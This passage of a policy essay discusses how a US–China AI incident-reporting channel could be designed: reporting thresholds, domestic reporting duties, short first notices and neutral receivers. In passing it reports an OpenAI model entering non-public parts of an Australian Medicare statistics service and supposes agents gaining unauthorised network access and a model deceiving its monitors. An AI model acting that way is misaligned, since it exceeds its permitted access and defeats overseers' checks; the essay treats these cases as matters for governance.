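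A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information about who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. The researcher Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

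Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China promised more cooperation on AI in its summary of the meeting, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That would go further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi saying more generally that AI should remain under human control. Neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's mentions a reporting threshold.

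The dialogue was a separate meeting. Both governments had confirmed it for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026). Neither appears to have published any results by early December. The September agreement remains a promise to build a channel, and the public cannot tell whether that channel is usable yet.

### Governments that do not hear from their own companies

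Even a well-staffed channel would carry little information if companies did not report to their governments. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Bills that would require this have stalled in Congress, and under the laws in California and New York, reports go to state offices. The voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September does not require reports to a regulator either. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is designing ways to report breaches and hacks, but it has no power to impose them.

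The Chinese government has more authority over its companies but divides it among several agencies. Lee and Hedlin name the internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China), the industry and science ministries, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency. Some of these agencies lack technical skill, and many of the best experts work at research institutes that cannot demand a company's logs or access to its strongest model. China's general cybersecurity rules require operators to report serious network incidents within hours. These rules would cover some break-ins by AI agents, but not a laboratory's discovery that a model had deceived its monitors.

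Lee and Hedlin want Washington to make testing of the most advanced models mandatory, with auditors the companies do not choose. In China, they would have the internet regulator set reporting rules while technical bodies develop and check the tests. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, similarly told the US broadcaster VOA that both governments need domestic systems that oblige large companies to report before they can agree on a threshold for telling each other.

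This order is sensible, but it doesn't have to delay the whole project. A government can still pass on what it learns from victims, the press and its own agencies. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, its operators might have noticed the intrusion before any American official heard of it.

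The channel should therefore carry questions as well as reports. A government whose hospital or ministry is under attack could send the other side the time, the addresses and samples of the traffic, and ask whether it recognises them. The other government would have 24 hours for a first reply, as under the health regulations, and would have to ask its companies to search their logs. Questions also make concealment easier to discover, because later evidence can contradict a denial.

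### Which events to start with

Triolo suggested that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger is better for a warning system because it applies before anyone is hurt and covers events that the victim can often see, where the inequality already favours reporting.

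His colleagues in the same discussion would add a faster route for the worst cases. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thought that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. The channel would need a severity level for such incidents, which could simply be a list of systems that always require a call to the leaders.

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, an undated policy memo, would have each government notify the other within 48 hours if an AI system killed or seriously harmed more than one person, caused losses above $200,000 or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. The loss threshold is too low, since an ordinary data breach can cost a company more than that, and the channel would fill with events that don't threaten the other country. The memo also leaves out near-misses, so an agent that moved through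 a ministry's network for a week without doing damage might not qualify.

| Arrangement | What requires a message | Deadline | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention | A radioactive release that may affect another country's safety | "Forthwith" | Voluntary |
| International Health Regulations | Four listed diseases, or two positive answers out of four | 24 hours after the assessment | Partly covered, since one case can be enough |
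| US–China memo | More than one person seriously harmed, $200,000 lost or infrastructure disrupted for over an hour | 48 hours | Left out |
| US–China channel, as announced | Undefined | None published | Undefined |

### Making a report cheaper to send

The simplest way to reduce the cost is to shorten the message. A first notice could contain the time, the networks affected, whether the event is still going on and a number to call. Suppose this cuts the cost of revealing secrets in the example from $120 million to $30 million, and the competitive cost from $100 million to $40 million. Reporting the stolen weights would then be worthwhile once the chance of discovery passed 7.5%, down from 45%. The missile launch notices under the 1988 agreement are about as short.

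A very short notice may be too little to act on, and "one of our agents is loose" could alarm a rival more than silence would. The Early Notification Convention deals with this by requiring further details after the first notice. For AI, a second message within a day could list the addresses the agent used and the files it left behind. Defenders need these details to find the agent, and the details reveal little about how the developer built the model. The memo, by contrast, would include a model card, which describes a model's abilities and limits. A developer would want to keep that information secret for an unreleased system.

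Governments could also agree that reporting an incident does not admit fault. A standard sentence in every report would make this clear, and officials could send the report without waiting for lawyers to settle who was to blame. But an attacker could break into a rival's systems and then report the intrusion as an accident, so the agreement would have to leave victims free to investigate, defend themselves and claim damages on their own evidence. The receiver can also partly check the claim by seeing whether the intrusion stops soon after the report, as a genuine accident should.

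A neutral receiver, such as the IAEA or the WHO, could collect reports from many countries, notice when two reports describe the same weakness, and ask a silent government for an explanation. It would also serve countries like Australia that a line between Washington and Beijing leaves out. But it could not hide who sent a report when only two countries have the strongest models, and passing reports through another office takes time and risks leaks. China's preference for the UN suggests that it might accept such a body, but the Trump administration has rejected central control of AI by international organisations. A neutral receiver is therefore unlikely soon, even if it would be useful later.

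Regular messages would make the channel familiar, as launch notices did for Washington and Moscow. Each government could send a short summary every month, including months with nothing to report, and staff could test the line every week. But China might suspend these exchanges, as it did with military contacts in August 2022. According to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, regular talks on safety at sea resumed only in April 2024.

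Those military contacts are more active now. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officers discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November and unsafe encounters at sea in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Disagreements inside the US administration have slowed a memorandum on preventing accidents. A monthly AI message would be one more contact that either side could suspend, but the other would notice at once if it stopped, whereas an unused emergency line can fail without anyone knowing.

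Technical institutes could handle much of the detail. The memo proposes an exchange between the US government's AI testing institute and the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese research bodies. Their staff would understand each other's reports and could compare tests without negotiating over chips, which might avoid the mismatch that spoiled the Geneva talks. But neither can compel a company to hand over its logs. Lee and Hedlin put the American institute's annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. The institutes also cannot get an urgent alert to a president at night, so each government would need a duty officer who receives alerts at any hour and passes the technical questions to the institute in the morning.

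The channel is currently tied to trade, as Bessent and He lead the AI dialogue within the trade consultations, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If the truce collapses, either government could suspend the dialogue, which would stop the warnings when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous. Washington and Beijing could avoid this by putting the channel in a separate one-page agreement, as Washington and Moscow did with missile notices in 1988.
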